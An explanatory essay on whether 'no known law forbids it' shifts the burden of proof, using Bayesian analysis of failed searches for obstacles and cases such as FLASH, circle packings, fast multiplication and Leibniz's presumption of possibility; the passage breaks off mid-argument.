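# Burden of proof for hard-to-test hypotheses that no known law forbids

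## What the argument says and the terms it needs

In science and philosophy, people often defend a hypothesis that they cannot easily test by pointing out that no known law of nature rules it out. Let S be a scenario, such as that a certain particle exists or that engineers will one day build a certain machine. The simplest version of the argument is that no known law forbids S, so S is possible, and therefore people should believe S, or at least those who doubt S must refute it.

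Examples come from different fields. Relativity does not exclude tachyons, hypothetical particles that always travel faster than light, and in 1969 the physicists Bilaniuk and Sudarshan wrote that if tachyons do not exist, "we ought to be able to say why not" (quoted by the historian Helge Kragh in *Physics and the Totalitarian Principle* (2019)). In 1959 Richard Feynman told the American Physical Society, in the talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), that he could see nothing in physics against arranging matter one atom at a time. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, everyone agrees that alien machines would obey physics, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) proposes keeping both natural and artificial explanations of a strange phenomenon open until someone proves one of them.

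Feynman's claim proved correct in 1989, when Don Eigler of IBM spelled out the company's initials with individual xenon atoms, as the Kavli Foundation's *Feynman's Vision* recounts. By contrast, nobody has found a tachyon. Neither outcome settles whether the reasoning was good, since bad arguments sometimes reach true conclusions and good ones sometimes reach false ones.

### The four steps

The argument conflates four inferences. Here, an obstacle is a law, theorem or principle that rules S out, whether or not anyone has found it.

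1. From no known obstacle to no obstacle.
2. From no obstacle to possible.
3. From possible to real, or at least probable.
4. From there to who must argue the case and what anyone should do about it.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

A hypothesis that no known law forbids may still be forbidden by a law not yet discovered. *Goedel and Physics* mentions that engineers kept looking for perpetual motion machines, which would run forever and do work without fuel, until physicists worked out thermodynamics in the nineteenth century. An engineer in 1700 could fairly have said that no known law forbade such a machine, though an undiscovered law did. In 1956 the physicist Murray Gell-Mann assumed that every process among strongly interacting particles takes place unless a conservation law forbids it. In a passage Kragh reproduces, Gell-Mann called this principle "somewhat dangerous"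 because laws beyond the ones he was proposing might forbid some of the processes he supposed to be allowed.

If "possible" means only that no law forbids a hypothesis, then any hypothesis that no law forbids is possible by definition. The argument runs into trouble when its conclusion uses "possible" in a stronger sense. Sometimes the word means achievable, as when the physicist David Deutsch holds that people can bring about any physical transformation that the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. Sometimes it means that something could happen here. Kurt Gödel found in 1949 that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows a rotating universe in which some travellers return to their own past. We don't live in Gödel's universe, though, since it does not expand and ours does.

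The philosopher John Norton accepts only two kinds of possibility, and by his definitions Gödel's time travel has only the weaker one. It is logically possible relative to general relativity, which in Norton's broad usage means only that it does not contradict the theory's laws. A scenario is empirically possible only if the evidence we have supports it, and that evidence counts against our living in Gödel's universe. Balázs Gyenis defends much of this in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025), but one of his own examples shows a drawback of Norton's rule. Suppose some future physics takes 93-dimensional springs as the basic objects of the world. Present evidence has no bearing on such springs, so by Norton's rule they are not empirically possible now, even if the world consists of them. Anyone who wants to allow for such surprises needs the weaker sense of possibility,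 which means only that a hypothesis does not contradict the laws of a given theory.

The inference from possible to probable fails more clearly. In Gyenis's example, quantum mechanics gives a probability slightly above zero that a person asleep in bed will be found levitating above the mattress two seconds later. The levitation is physically possible, with no concern that a hidden law forbids it, but it will never happen in the history of the universe. The inference from possible to real has still had distinguished supporters, including Paul Dirac, who in 1931 expected magnetic monopoles (particles with a single magnetic pole) to exist because theory allowed them.

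Finally, agreeing on how probable S is does not settle what to do. Given a one-in-three chance of rain, a farmer with cut hay should go out to bring it in, while an office worker can ignore the forecast. Nor does agreeing on what the laws of physics allow settle who has the burden of proof. The astronomer Iosif Shklovsky held that "every object must be assumed natural until proven otherwise", and Freeman Dyson endorsed the rule. *The Beginning and the End* accepts the same physics but rejects the rule, because researchers can always replace a refuted natural explanation with another. This is a fair complaint about a rule under which the burden could never be discharged. It does not show that natural and artificial explanations should start on equal terms, which would take some reason to think that artificial objects are not very rare among strange ones.

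### Three senses of "possible"

In ordinary speech, "cannot" can mean that something is ruled out for any of several reasons. Four examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012). The meanings of words rule out a married bachelor, a law of nature rules out travelling faster than light, present aircraft are too slow to get from London to New York in under an hour, and the evidence rules out Fred as the killer. "Possible" varies in the same way, and three of its senses matter most here.

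A scenario is logically possible if it contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if it is compatible with the actual laws of nature, including those that nobody knows yet. It is epistemically possible if what we know does not rule it out. The three come apart in every direction:

| Scenario | Logically possible? | Physically possible? | Epistemically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perpetual motion machine | Yes | No, if thermodynamics is right | Yes for an engineer in 1700, no today |
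| A universe with nothing in it | Yes | Yes, by the dynamical laws of every fundamental theory since the seventeenth century | No, since we can see that there is matter |
| An even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes | No, if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof | No, on the same condition | Yes |

The empty universe is Gyenis's example, and the even number comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It remains unproved, and *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treated it as a conjecture this December. We can truly say that it may be true and that it may be false, because both statements describe what we know. As statements about mathematics they would contradict each other,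 since a mathematical claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false.

The argument from no known law is weakest in its step from an epistemic premise, about what we know, to the physical conclusion people want from it, about what the world permits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that nobody can infer facts about one kind of possibility from facts about the other. It is right that the physical conclusion can't be deduced from the epistemic premise. But the claim goes too far if it means that our ignorance of an obstacle is never evidence, because a long and competent search that finds no obstacle is surely some evidence that none exists.

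The premise that no known law forbids S is unclear about whose knowledge counts. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a salvage crew whose mate misreads an old log and says that a sunken ship may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would have shown that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judged that the mate had said something false. One way to explain this verdict is that "it might be so" is true only if the relevant community has no information against the claim and no relevant way of getting any. What counts as relevant depends on context. Someone who says that no known law forbids S, without having done the afternoon's calculation that would show otherwise, is in the mate's position.

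Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to rule a claim out. On a strict standard, our knowledge must entail that the claim is false. On a looser standard, our knowledge need only make the claim sufficiently improbable, so a levitating sleeper is no longer an epistemic possibility.

The term "law" is no simpler. Philosophers of physics usually define physical possibility relative to a theory, so that a scenario is possible according to theory T if it is consistent with T's laws. Gyenis points out that, strictly speaking, no scenario is compatible with all the best theories at once, because general relativity and the Standard Model (the accepted theory of particles and their non-gravitational forces) contradict each other. In practice people check S against the theory that covers it and assume that the contradiction doesn't matter there. This is mostly reasonable, but less so for scenarios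 that involve both strong gravity and quantum effects.

Doubt about the laws also helps the defender of S, up to a point, because a known law that forbids S may turn out to be wrong. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that a proof is no better than its assumptions, so even the ban on faster-than-light travel holds only "to our best current knowledge". But the same doubt weakens "no known law forbids S" just as much, since that too is a statement about our best current knowledge.

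### How hard is "hard to test"?

Hypotheses vary in how hard they are to test, and the same hypothesis can be easy or very hard to test depending on how precisely its defenders state it. Some theories that go beyond the Standard Model require the proton to decay, and Kragh puts the present lower limit on its half-life at about 10^34 years. Thirty thousand tonnes of water contain about 10^34 protons. If the half-life were right at the limit, a tank of that size would produce one decay about every year and a half, so physicists can test that hypothesis, though doing so is expensive.

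If the half-life were instead 10^40 years, the same yield would take thirty cubic kilometres of water with detectors throughout. The test is possible in principle but far beyond present instruments.

If someone claims that protons decay sooner or later without giving a half-life, no search could refute the claim, because finding no decay is always compatible with a longer half-life. Kragh finds the same defect in the principle of plenitude, the doctrine that whatever the laws of nature allow exists or happens somewhere. Kragh argues that nobody can test the principle once its defenders add "at some time", past or future. But a single well-recorded decay would confirm the claim about protons, so a hypothesis can be testable even if it is impossible to refute. A hypothesis is completely untestable only if every possible observer would see exactly the same things whether it were true or false.

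### Credence, evidence and the burden of proof

Numbers help specify how much a piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior probability of S is the credence in S before taking a given piece of evidence, E, into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable E is if S is true than if S is false.

Bayes' rule ties these together. The probability of S given E is P(E|S) × P(S) / P(E), where P(E|S) is the probability of E if S is true. The same formula holds for not-S, and dividing one by the other cancels P(E). What remains is the rule in its odds form:

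$$\frac{P(S|E)}{P(\text{not-}S|E)} = \frac{P(E|S)}{P(E|\text{not-}S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not-}S)}$$

The new odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Suppose the prior odds on S are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. The new odds are 10 to 99, so the probability of S is 10/109, or about 9%.

Counting cases shows why it stays so low. Imagine 10,000 hypotheses like S, of which 100 are true. If the evidence turns up for half of the true ones and one in twenty of the false ones, it turns up for 50 true hypotheses and 495 false ones. So S is still very probably false, even though the evidence favours it ten to one.

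The rule also applies when an experiment detects nothing. Suppose a proton-decay experiment had an even chance of recording a decay if S were true, and it records nothing. That result was certain if S is false and half as probable if S is true, so the likelihood ratio is one half, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 198. If the experiment could never have detected a decay, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The fact that nobody has refuted a hypothesis therefore doesn't support it if nobody could have refuted it.

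Norton holds that no universal formal theory, including a formula of this kind, governs all reasoning from evidence, because facts about the subject matter determine how strong an inference is. If several samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, it is safe to conclude that all bismuth does. The same inference from several samples of wax is poor, because chemical elements generally have fixed melting points and waxes generally do not. He is right that Bayes' rule cannot supply its own inputs, and when hypotheses are hard to test, people disagree about those inputs. But the rule can still be used to work out what else someone must accept if they claim a particular input.

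A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence or argument for a position. If nobody does, the position loses by default. Some people assign the burden to the side whose claim starts out less probable (an evidential burden), while others assign it according to which mistake would be worse (a prudential burden).

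## What a failed search for an obstacle shows

Inferring that there is no obstacle to S because nobody has found one is an argument from ignorance. Logic textbooks usually classify such arguments as fallacies, and the stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet people accept many arguments of the same form. If fifty trials of a drug turn up no side effects, most of us conclude that the drug is safe.

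Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, accounts for the difference by a premise that people usually leave unspoken. For the argument from no known law, the full version runs like this:

1. Nobody has found an obstacle to S.
2. If there were an obstacle, somebody would have found it.
3. So there is no obstacle.

The argument depends almost entirely on line 2. Writers on argument, following the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, call it the epistemic closure condition. (Epistemologists use the same name for an unrelated principle about what follows from things we know.) A body of knowledge is closed on a question if it would contain every relevant fact. A railway timetable is closed on where a train stops, so if Hatfield isn't listed, the train doesn't stop there.

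Closure comes in degrees. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and hearing that he hasn't said he isn't. This answer is worthless if nobody has replied yet and conclusive if everybody has. In between, your confidence that Smith is coming should rise with the number of replies. The argument from no known law closely resembles this case, because someone who makes it also treats the lack of a "no" as a "yes".

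Hinton would not call the case where every reply has come in an argument from ignorance. Someone who reads the complete list of football World Cup winners and concludes that Poland has never won isn't ignorant of anything relevant. That seems right, but here the disagreement is only about what to call the argument. A complete list is the limiting case of a search, where the chance of missing something is zero.

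At the other extreme, nobody has looked. As with proton decay, finding nothing counts against a hypothesis only if the search could have found something. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, applies the same rule to bear tracks. The absence of tracks around a cabin is evidence that no bear came by, but not if the observer never went outside to check or has a friend who erases any tracks he sees.

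Some good arguments from ignorance don't seem to need closure. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* discusses this objection and gives the example of the presumption of innocence, under which a court acquits for lack of evidence even if a guilty person might well have left none. But an acquittal settles how to treat the defendant, not how likely the defendant is to be innocent, and the first step of the argument needs an estimate of likelihood.

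### The probability of an obstacle that nobody has found

Let o be the prior probability that S faces an obstacle, and let d be the detection rate, the probability that the searches made so far would have found an obstacle if there were one. There are two ways to end up with no known obstacle. Either an obstacle exists and the searchers missed it, which has probability o(1 − d), or none exists, which has probability 1 − o. The probability that an obstacle exists, given that nobody has found one, is the share of the total that belongs to the missed obstacles:

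$$P(\text{obstacle} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{o(1-d)}{o(1-d) + 1 - o}$$

Suppose o is 0.5. If the searches were thorough, with d = 0.9, the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If they were weak, with d = 0.1, it gives 0.45/0.95, or about 47%, barely below the initial 50%. Equivalently, a failed search multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 1 − d.

| Prior probability of an obstacle (o) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
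|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

If an obstacle was probable to begin with, a thorough search that finds none still leaves a 47% chance that one exists. A weak search that finds none leaves the same chance if the odds started even. So two people can agree on how good the search was and still disagree about S because they began with different values of o.

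The claim "No known law forbids S" is often based on a very modest search, in which someone checked S against each law on a list of known laws. The detection rate d of that search is the probability that an obstacle, if there is one, is on the list, times the probability that the checker would notice it there. If those are 60% and 90%, d is 54%, and a scenario that started with a 50% chance of facing an obstacle still has about a 32% chance after the search finds none. Even perfect checking would raise d only to 60%.

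The formula also assumes that searchers never announce an obstacle that isn't there. If they do so with probability f when S is unobstructed, the multiplier for the odds is (1 − d)/(1 − f) instead. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.2, that is 0.125 rather than 0.1. The correction matters only when f is close to d, meaning the searchers are doing little better than guessing.

Hahn and colleagues apply the same mathematics to drug tests, and it explains why finding an obstacle usually counts for much more than failing to find one. Suppose a drug has an even chance of being toxic, and a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A positive result makes the drug 93% likely to be toxic (0.70/0.75), but a negative result makes it only 76% likely to be safe (0.95/1.25). The difference is extreme for proofs of impossibility, because a checked proof is hardly ever wrong, while searches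 for a proof often fail whether or not one exists.

### How people judge these arguments

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people weigh arguments from ignorance in roughly this way. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) gave participants short dialogues in which one character tries to convince another of a claim, such as that a drug has no side effects. They varied the amount of evidence (one test or fifty), how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion, and whether the evidence was positive ("a toxic effect was observed, so the drug is toxic") or negative ("no toxic effects were observed, so it is not"). Participants found the arguments more convincing when there were fifty tests and when the listener already leaned toward the conclusion. They also found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, as the mathematics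 predicts for most realistic tests. Oaksford and Hahn concluded that the textbook fallacies are weak inductive arguments and that nothing is wrong with their form.

That experiment used only two topics, so Hahn and colleagues ran two more experiments. In one, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read dialogues about four subjects, such as whether to privatise public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. The evidence came either from a good source, such as a research body, or from a poor one, such as a television street interview. The source made a large difference, with ratings averaging 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones. Ratings averaged 4.53 for positive arguments and 4.27 for negative ones, and 4.47 when the listener was "fairly convinced" beforehand and 4.32 when the listener "sort of believed" the claim. These last two differences were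 statistically significant but tiny.

The other experiment is closer to the argument from no known law. In it, 72 undergraduates each saw four arguments, one per source of information: a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Some had the same form as the ghost argument, for example that a secret treaty exists because no newspaper article says that it doesn't. These arguments were rated 3.36 out of 10 on average. Hahn and colleagues point out that this is significantly above zero, but that is a weak test because ratings couldn't go below zero.

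The differences between the sources are better evidence. For the library, participants gave 6.16 to the inference that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't list it as missing, but only 4.0 to the inference that it isn't there because the catalogue doesn't list it as present. Presumably they expect a catalogue to record the books that are out. They rated the two kinds of inference equally for the newspaper archive, and rated the ghost-type argument lower for the hospital notes and the timetable. So the form of the argument doesn't determine its strength, and what people think the source would have recorded seems to matter a good deal.

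None of this shows that people get the amounts right, since nobody asked the participants for probabilities. But it does help with the ghost argument, which Hahn and colleagues say is weak because we doubt that our tests could detect either the presence or the absence of ghosts, and because ghosts were already improbable. In the terms used here, d is low and o is high.

### Estimating o and d

The natural way to estimate o is from the record of similar proposals. Ghirardi (2013), in *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning*, reports that since the 1970s physicists have proposed many schemes for using quantum mechanics to send signals faster than light, and that every one contained a mistake. If there had been twenty schemes and all had failed, Laplace's rule of succession (add one to the failures and two to the total) would put the chance that the next one fails at 21/22,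 or about 95%.

It is hard to decide which past proposals count as similar. A faster-than-light signalling scheme that uses a laser could be compared with earlier signalling schemes, which failed, or with other proposals about lasers, which have a much better record. No general rule settles the choice, but it helps to ask which feature of the proposal would be astonishing if it worked. For a faster-than-light telegraph that is clearly the signalling, so the relevant comparison is with the earlier schemes that failed.

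The value of d depends on who looked, for how long, and for what kind of obstacle. If a competent person who spends a month on S has a 5% chance of finding an obstacle that exists, then d is about 14% after three people have independently done so, and over 99% after a hundred have. Most scenarios defended with "no known law forbids it" have had much closer to three such searches than a hundred, because few researchers bother to refute a proposal that nobody is acting on. The few who do spend months on one are often its supporters, who are not the most likely to notice its flaws.

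Even a hundred searchers may miss an obstacle if they all think alike. The 99% figure depends on each searcher having an independent chance of finding it. If their shared methods can't reveal that kind of obstacle, later searches add no evidence to the first.

Past discoveries also tend to make d look too high. One could list the obstacles that scientists have found and how long each took to find, but the list would leave out those that nobody has found yet, which are in effect the hardest cases.

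### FLASH and the copying of photons

In early 1981, the journal *Foundations of Physics* was considering a paper by Nick Herbert, a California physicist without a university post, that described a device for sending signals faster than light. He called the device FLASH, for "First Laser-Amplified Superluminal Hookup".

The device starts with a pair of entangled photons, whose measurement results are correlated however far apart the photons are. One photon goes to Alice and the other to Bob. Alice measures the polarisation of hers in one of two ways, and Bob's photon then behaves as though it had a definite polarisation of the kind she chose. If Bob could find out which kind, he would have received a message instantly. He can't do this with a single photon, because measuring it gives him only one result, which is compatible with either choice.

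Herbert proposed passing Bob's photon through a laser tube that would make many identical copies of it. Amblard and Drezet (2026), in *Arrival-time distributions as a probe of the preferred foliation*, work through the counts for particles with spin. If Bob gets 100,000 copies and measures half along one axis and half along another, all 50,000 measured along the axis Alice used end up in the same channel, while the other 50,000 split evenly, about 25,000 each way. Bob can then tell which axis Alice chose by seeing which half split.

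Asher Peres, one of the two referees of Herbert's paper, recalls in *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name* that he saw at once the paper had to be wrong, because it contradicted special relativity. Herbert's reasoning did not involve relativity, so the mistake had to be somewhere else. Peres told the editor that the paper was obviously wrong but recommended publishing it, because finding the error would lead to progress. The other referee, GianCarlo Ghirardi, recommended rejection in a report that contained a special case of what is now the no-cloning theorem. The journal published the paper in 1982. That August, William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek submitted a general proof to one journal, and Dennis Dieks submitted his to another within a week.

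The proof is short. Suppose that a machine correctly copies a horizontally polarised photon, H, and a vertically polarised one, V, so that H becomes HH and V becomes VV. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that whatever the machine does to a combination of H and V is the same combination of what it does to each. So it turns the photon aH + bV into

$$a\,HH + b\,VV$$

whereas two real copies of that photon would be

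$$(aH + bV)(aH + bV) = a^2\,HH + ab\,HV + ab\,VH + b^2\,VV.$$

These are the same only if a or b is zero. A machine that copies H and V perfectly must therefore fail on all the photons in between, which are the ones Herbert needed.

Physicists at the time knew of no general argument that copying was impossible, and Ghirardi writes that there was none. But Ortigoso (2018), in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, found that James Park had published a full proof in 1970, in the first issue of *Foundations of Physics*, which later printed Herbert's paper. Park was studying whether one can measure a particle without disturbing it, and he mentioned the proof in neither his abstract nor his conclusions. Ortigoso counted eleven citations of the paper in the following decades, none of them for the proof. Peres was an author of two of the citing papers, and Wootters of one.

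In 1981 a defender of FLASH could have sincerely said that no known law forbade the copying step. But the detection rate, d, was very low, because almost nobody had asked whether one did, even though modern quantum mechanics was more than fifty years old and the proof takes a few lines. Once people asked, the answer came quickly. A referee had part of it in his report, and two teams had all of it the next year. Only effort aimed at the question counts towards d, and a theory's age tells us little about that effort.

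Peres rightly set o close to 1 before he had found any flaw, because of what the device would have done if it had worked. With o at 0.99, the chance of an obstacle would still have been 91% after a search with a 90% detection rate found nothing wrong. Someone who considered only the copying step, and knew that lasers routinely amplify light, would have set o much too low.

In April 2026 Amblard and Drezet proposed a new way to signal faster than light, which they compare with FLASH. Theorems that rule out such signals assume that the statistics of every measurement take a mathematical form known as a POVM. In 2019 Siddhant Das and Detlef Dürr used de Broglie–Bohm theory, a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions, to calculate how long certain particles take to reach a detector. The arrival-time statistics they predicted don't take the POVM form, so the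 theorems don't apply to them. If the predictions are even roughly right, Alice could choose the direction of a magnet and Bob could work out her choice from the arrival times of about 100,000 particles.

They concede that the failure of FLASH in a 2007 experiment might lead one to dismiss their proposal too. They reply that FLASH was never fully specified. If Bob makes his copies before Alice measures, his photon has no polarisation of its own to copy, and Herbert's description doesn't determine what happens. Their own theory includes a true order of distant events and makes a definite prediction whichever comes first.

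This is a real advantage, but I expect it to change o very little, because a definite prediction can still be false and the earlier schemes failed for many different reasons. Amblard and Drezet acknowledge that people who are sure signalling is impossible can treat the result as a refutation of the predicted arrival times, and in particular of the shortcut behind them, which is to calculate the particle's path as though the detector were not there. Peres reasoned the same way in 1981. Amblard and Drezet ask for an experiment to settle the question, and since theirs seems feasible, that is probably a better use of effort than looking for another theorem.

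### An obstacle that nobody had listed

An Apollonian circle packing starts with three circles that all touch one another. Exactly two other circles touch all three. The packing is formed by adding both, then doing the same for each new trio of touching circles, forever. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for the outer circle that contains the rest. If the first four curvatures are whole numbers, so are all the others.

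Number theorists knew one kind of restriction on which whole numbers appear as curvatures in a packing. If the curvatures have no common factor, they leave only six or eight of the 24 possible remainders when divided by 24. Elena Fuchs proved that there are no other restrictions of this kind. The local-global conjecture, proposed in 2003 and revised in 2011, is that there are no further obstacles, so every number with an allowed remainder appears, with finitely many exceptions.

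The evidence for the conjecture looked good. Large curvatures tend to appear many times, so it seemed unlikely that any large allowed number would be missed. In 2014 Jean Bourgain and Alex Kontorovich proved that the missing numbers make up a vanishing share of the allowed ones. In the summer of 2023, a student research programme at the University of Colorado Boulder produced a disproof. *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false* (Haag, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) shows that in many packings whole families of numbers, such as all the perfect squares, never appear.

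One of their examples is the packing that starts from curvatures −3, 5, 8 and 8. Take two touching circles whose curvatures a and b have no common factor. If b is a prime number, ask whether a leaves the same remainder as some perfect square on division by b, and write down a plus for yes and a minus for no. (There is a standard extension of this sign to values of b that aren't prime.) The proof then has four parts:

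- For a given circle, every neighbour with no common factor gives the same sign, so the sign belongs to the circle.
- Quadratic reciprocity, a theorem that Gauss proved around 1800, relates whether a is a square with respect to b to whether b is a square with respect to a. In this packing it forces two touching circles to have the same sign.
- One can get from any circle to any other by steps of this kind, so the whole packing has a single sign. Here 8 leaves remainder 3 on division by 5, while squares leave only 0, 1 or 4, so the sign is minus.
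- A circle whose curvature is a perfect square would have to have a plus. So there are none.

The numbers 36 and 144 have allowed remainders in this packing, but neither is a curvature. Haag and colleagues sort packings into fourteen types and find missing families of this sort, built on squares or fourth powers, in twelve of them. The conjecture may still be true for the other two types.

The earlier finding that the missing numbers were rare was correct, but it was about as likely with this obstacle as without it. Bourgain and Kontorovich proved that a packing contains nearly all the allowed numbers. Only a thousand of the first million whole numbers are squares, so a packing can miss every square and still fit their result.

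It also shows that a search can be certain to detect one kind of obstacle and unable to detect another. Fuchs's proof would have detected any further restriction on remainders, but could not have detected one that came from reciprocity. If a mathematician in 2012 had thought that any further obstacle was equally likely to be of either kind, d was 0.5, and the probability of an obstacle should have fallen only from one in two to one in three. But that mathematician would have had to allow for a kind of obstacle that nobody had described. Leaving some probability for "something else" does this. It feels arbitrary, but leaving none is worse.

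The necessary tools already existed, since reciprocity was two centuries old. Haag and colleagues first noticed the pattern while working on a different problem, when they saw that numbers of the form 24m² and 8n², with n not divisible by 3, never occurred in the same packing.

Finding one obstacle of this kind changed both estimates for related cases. *The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings* (2025) also uses reciprocity to disprove the conjecture for four more types of packing. But Kontorovich has proved it for a family of sphere packings. So o should be fairly high for a new circle packing of a similar kind. A search for reciprocity obstacles is now easy and would probably find one if it existed.

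Haag and colleagues now conjecture instead that only finitely many numbers are missing once the new families are set aside. They checked various packings up to limits between 10 billion and a trillion, and the data seem to fit. But this is also a claim that no further obstacles exist, so it deserves the same caution as the old conjecture.

### Multiplication, where experts expected an obstacle

Integer multiplication differs from the two cases above, where people had missed an obstacle that existed. Most experts believed in an obstacle that nobody had found, and there wasn't one. Here the scenario S is a method that multiplies two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, and the obstacle would be a theorem that no such method exists.

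The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, which is a trillion for numbers with a million digits. Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster way in 1960, which Scientific American illustrates with 12 × 34. The schoolbook method needs four small products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method needs only three: 1 × 3, 2 × 4 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4). Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, which is the sum of the other two schoolbook products. The answer is then 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Repeating the trick on smaller pieces reduces the total to about n^1.58 steps.

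In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply n-digit numbers in a number of steps within a small factor of n log n, and conjectured that n log n itself was achievable. In 2019 Harvey and van der Hoeven found a method that achieves it, which they present in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. For million-digit numbers, n log n is about twenty million, not counting constant factors, which are enormous for this method.

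Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, says that n log n was "widely believed to be optimal". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its AI, including a method that multiplies integers in about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is 2^−182. Harvey observes that most of the other results were at least expected to be true, but this one was not. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes it as breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

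The improvement is far too small to matter in practice, but the size of ε is irrelevant to whether an obstacle existed. Volunteers have since verified the method with Lean, a program that checks proofs, and raised ε to about 2^−14, according to the computer scientist Bill Gasarch in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026).

The experts were right to ignore the lack of a proof, because it is very hard to prove that no fast method exists, so d was tiny. Someone who started at o = 0.9 with d = 0.05 should still have been at about 89.5% after decades without a proof. The experts' mistake was in their starting value of o.

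Taste was part of the reason people expected n log n to be the final bound for multiplication. Gasarch admits that he finds a bound more plausible as the final answer if it is a "pretty" number, and n log n is very pretty. This rule has a poor record. For a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short round trip through a set of cities, the best method from 1976 guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times the shortest. Some people thought that 1.5 was optimal, but in 2020 three researchers beat it by 1/10^36. Karatsuba's result is an equally clear reason to be wary of presumed barriers in multiplication itself.

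In matrix multiplication, by contrast, there turned out to be an obstacle. Let ω be the smallest exponent such that one can multiply two n × n grids of numbers in about n^ω steps. The obvious method gives 3, Strassen got it down to 2.81 in 1969, and by the summer of 2026 the best known value was about 2.371. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues over the decades say with extreme confidence that ω is 2, which implies that no obstacle prevents getting there. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for or against 2. In October OpenAI's AI reached 2.25, and on 24 November it proved that ω is exactly 2.25, so no method can get down to 2.

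Aaronson had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than solving the open problem of P versus NP. On that view d was close to zero, so the long failure to find an obstacle was no reason to think that none existed. His colleagues could rely only on o, and they had set it too low.

The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is an intermediate case. Its step count of about n log n had been the benchmark since 1965. On the same day in November, OpenAI published a proof that the true minimum is about n times the square root of log n for linear circuits, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that an outsider has since rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof. So there is an obstacle to speeding up the Fourier transform, but it lies well below n log n.

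These results also change the detection rate, d, for similar questions. Until this autumn, people could hardly ever prove limits on algorithms, so the lack of a proof was almost no evidence that there was no limit. If AI systems keep proving such limits, a serious attempt that fails to find one will become some evidence that none exists. The detection rate depends on the search and its date, so people who cite an old failure to find an obstacle should use the rate for that search.

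## Whether a claim may be presumed possible until it is disproved

People often can't estimate well how likely an obstacle is, or how likely the searches so far were to find it. They wouldn't need to if there were a presumption of possibility, which would require everyone to count S as possible until somebody proved it impossible, however hard anyone had looked. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, held that "every being ought to be judged possible until the contrary is proved". The philosopher Robert Adams quotes and attacks this rule in *Presumption and the Necessary Existence of God* (1988).

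Leibniz, who had trained as a lawyer, took the idea of presumption from the law. Blank (2020), in *Presumptions and Cognitive Simplicity in Leibniz and Early Modern Legal Theory*, traces it to Roman law and describes how sixteenth-century jurists used it. Some of their presumptions rested on experience, such as that a person missing for many years is dead. Others rested on the authority of the law alone, such as the presumption of innocence, which a judge can apply without believing that the defendant is innocent.

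Adams points out that Leibniz wanted his rule to govern belief as well as conduct, so the presumption of innocence is a poor model for it. Lærke, in *La démonstration présomptive a priori de l'existence de Dieu*, compares the rule to a detective's refusal to drop any suspect who has no alibi. That is sensible, but a detective with five suspects doesn't believe that all five are guilty. The comparison supports keeping S under consideration, which is much less than Leibniz wanted.

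### What Leibniz used the rule for

Descartes and others had argued that God exists because God is, by definition, a being whose essence includes existence. Leibniz thought this ontological argument was incomplete, because a definition can hide a contradiction. One of his examples was the fastest possible motion. The idea seems coherent, but if a wheel turned at the fastest possible speed, the end of a spoke extended beyond the rim would move faster still. So the argument shows only that if God is possible, God exists.

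Modern versions reach the same point using the idea of a Necessary God, meaning one that exists necessarily if it exists at all. Let N be the claim that a Necessary God exists, and write ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily".

1. By definition, if N is true then it is necessarily true: □(N → □N).
2. So if N is possible, it is possible that N is necessary: ◇N → ◇□N.
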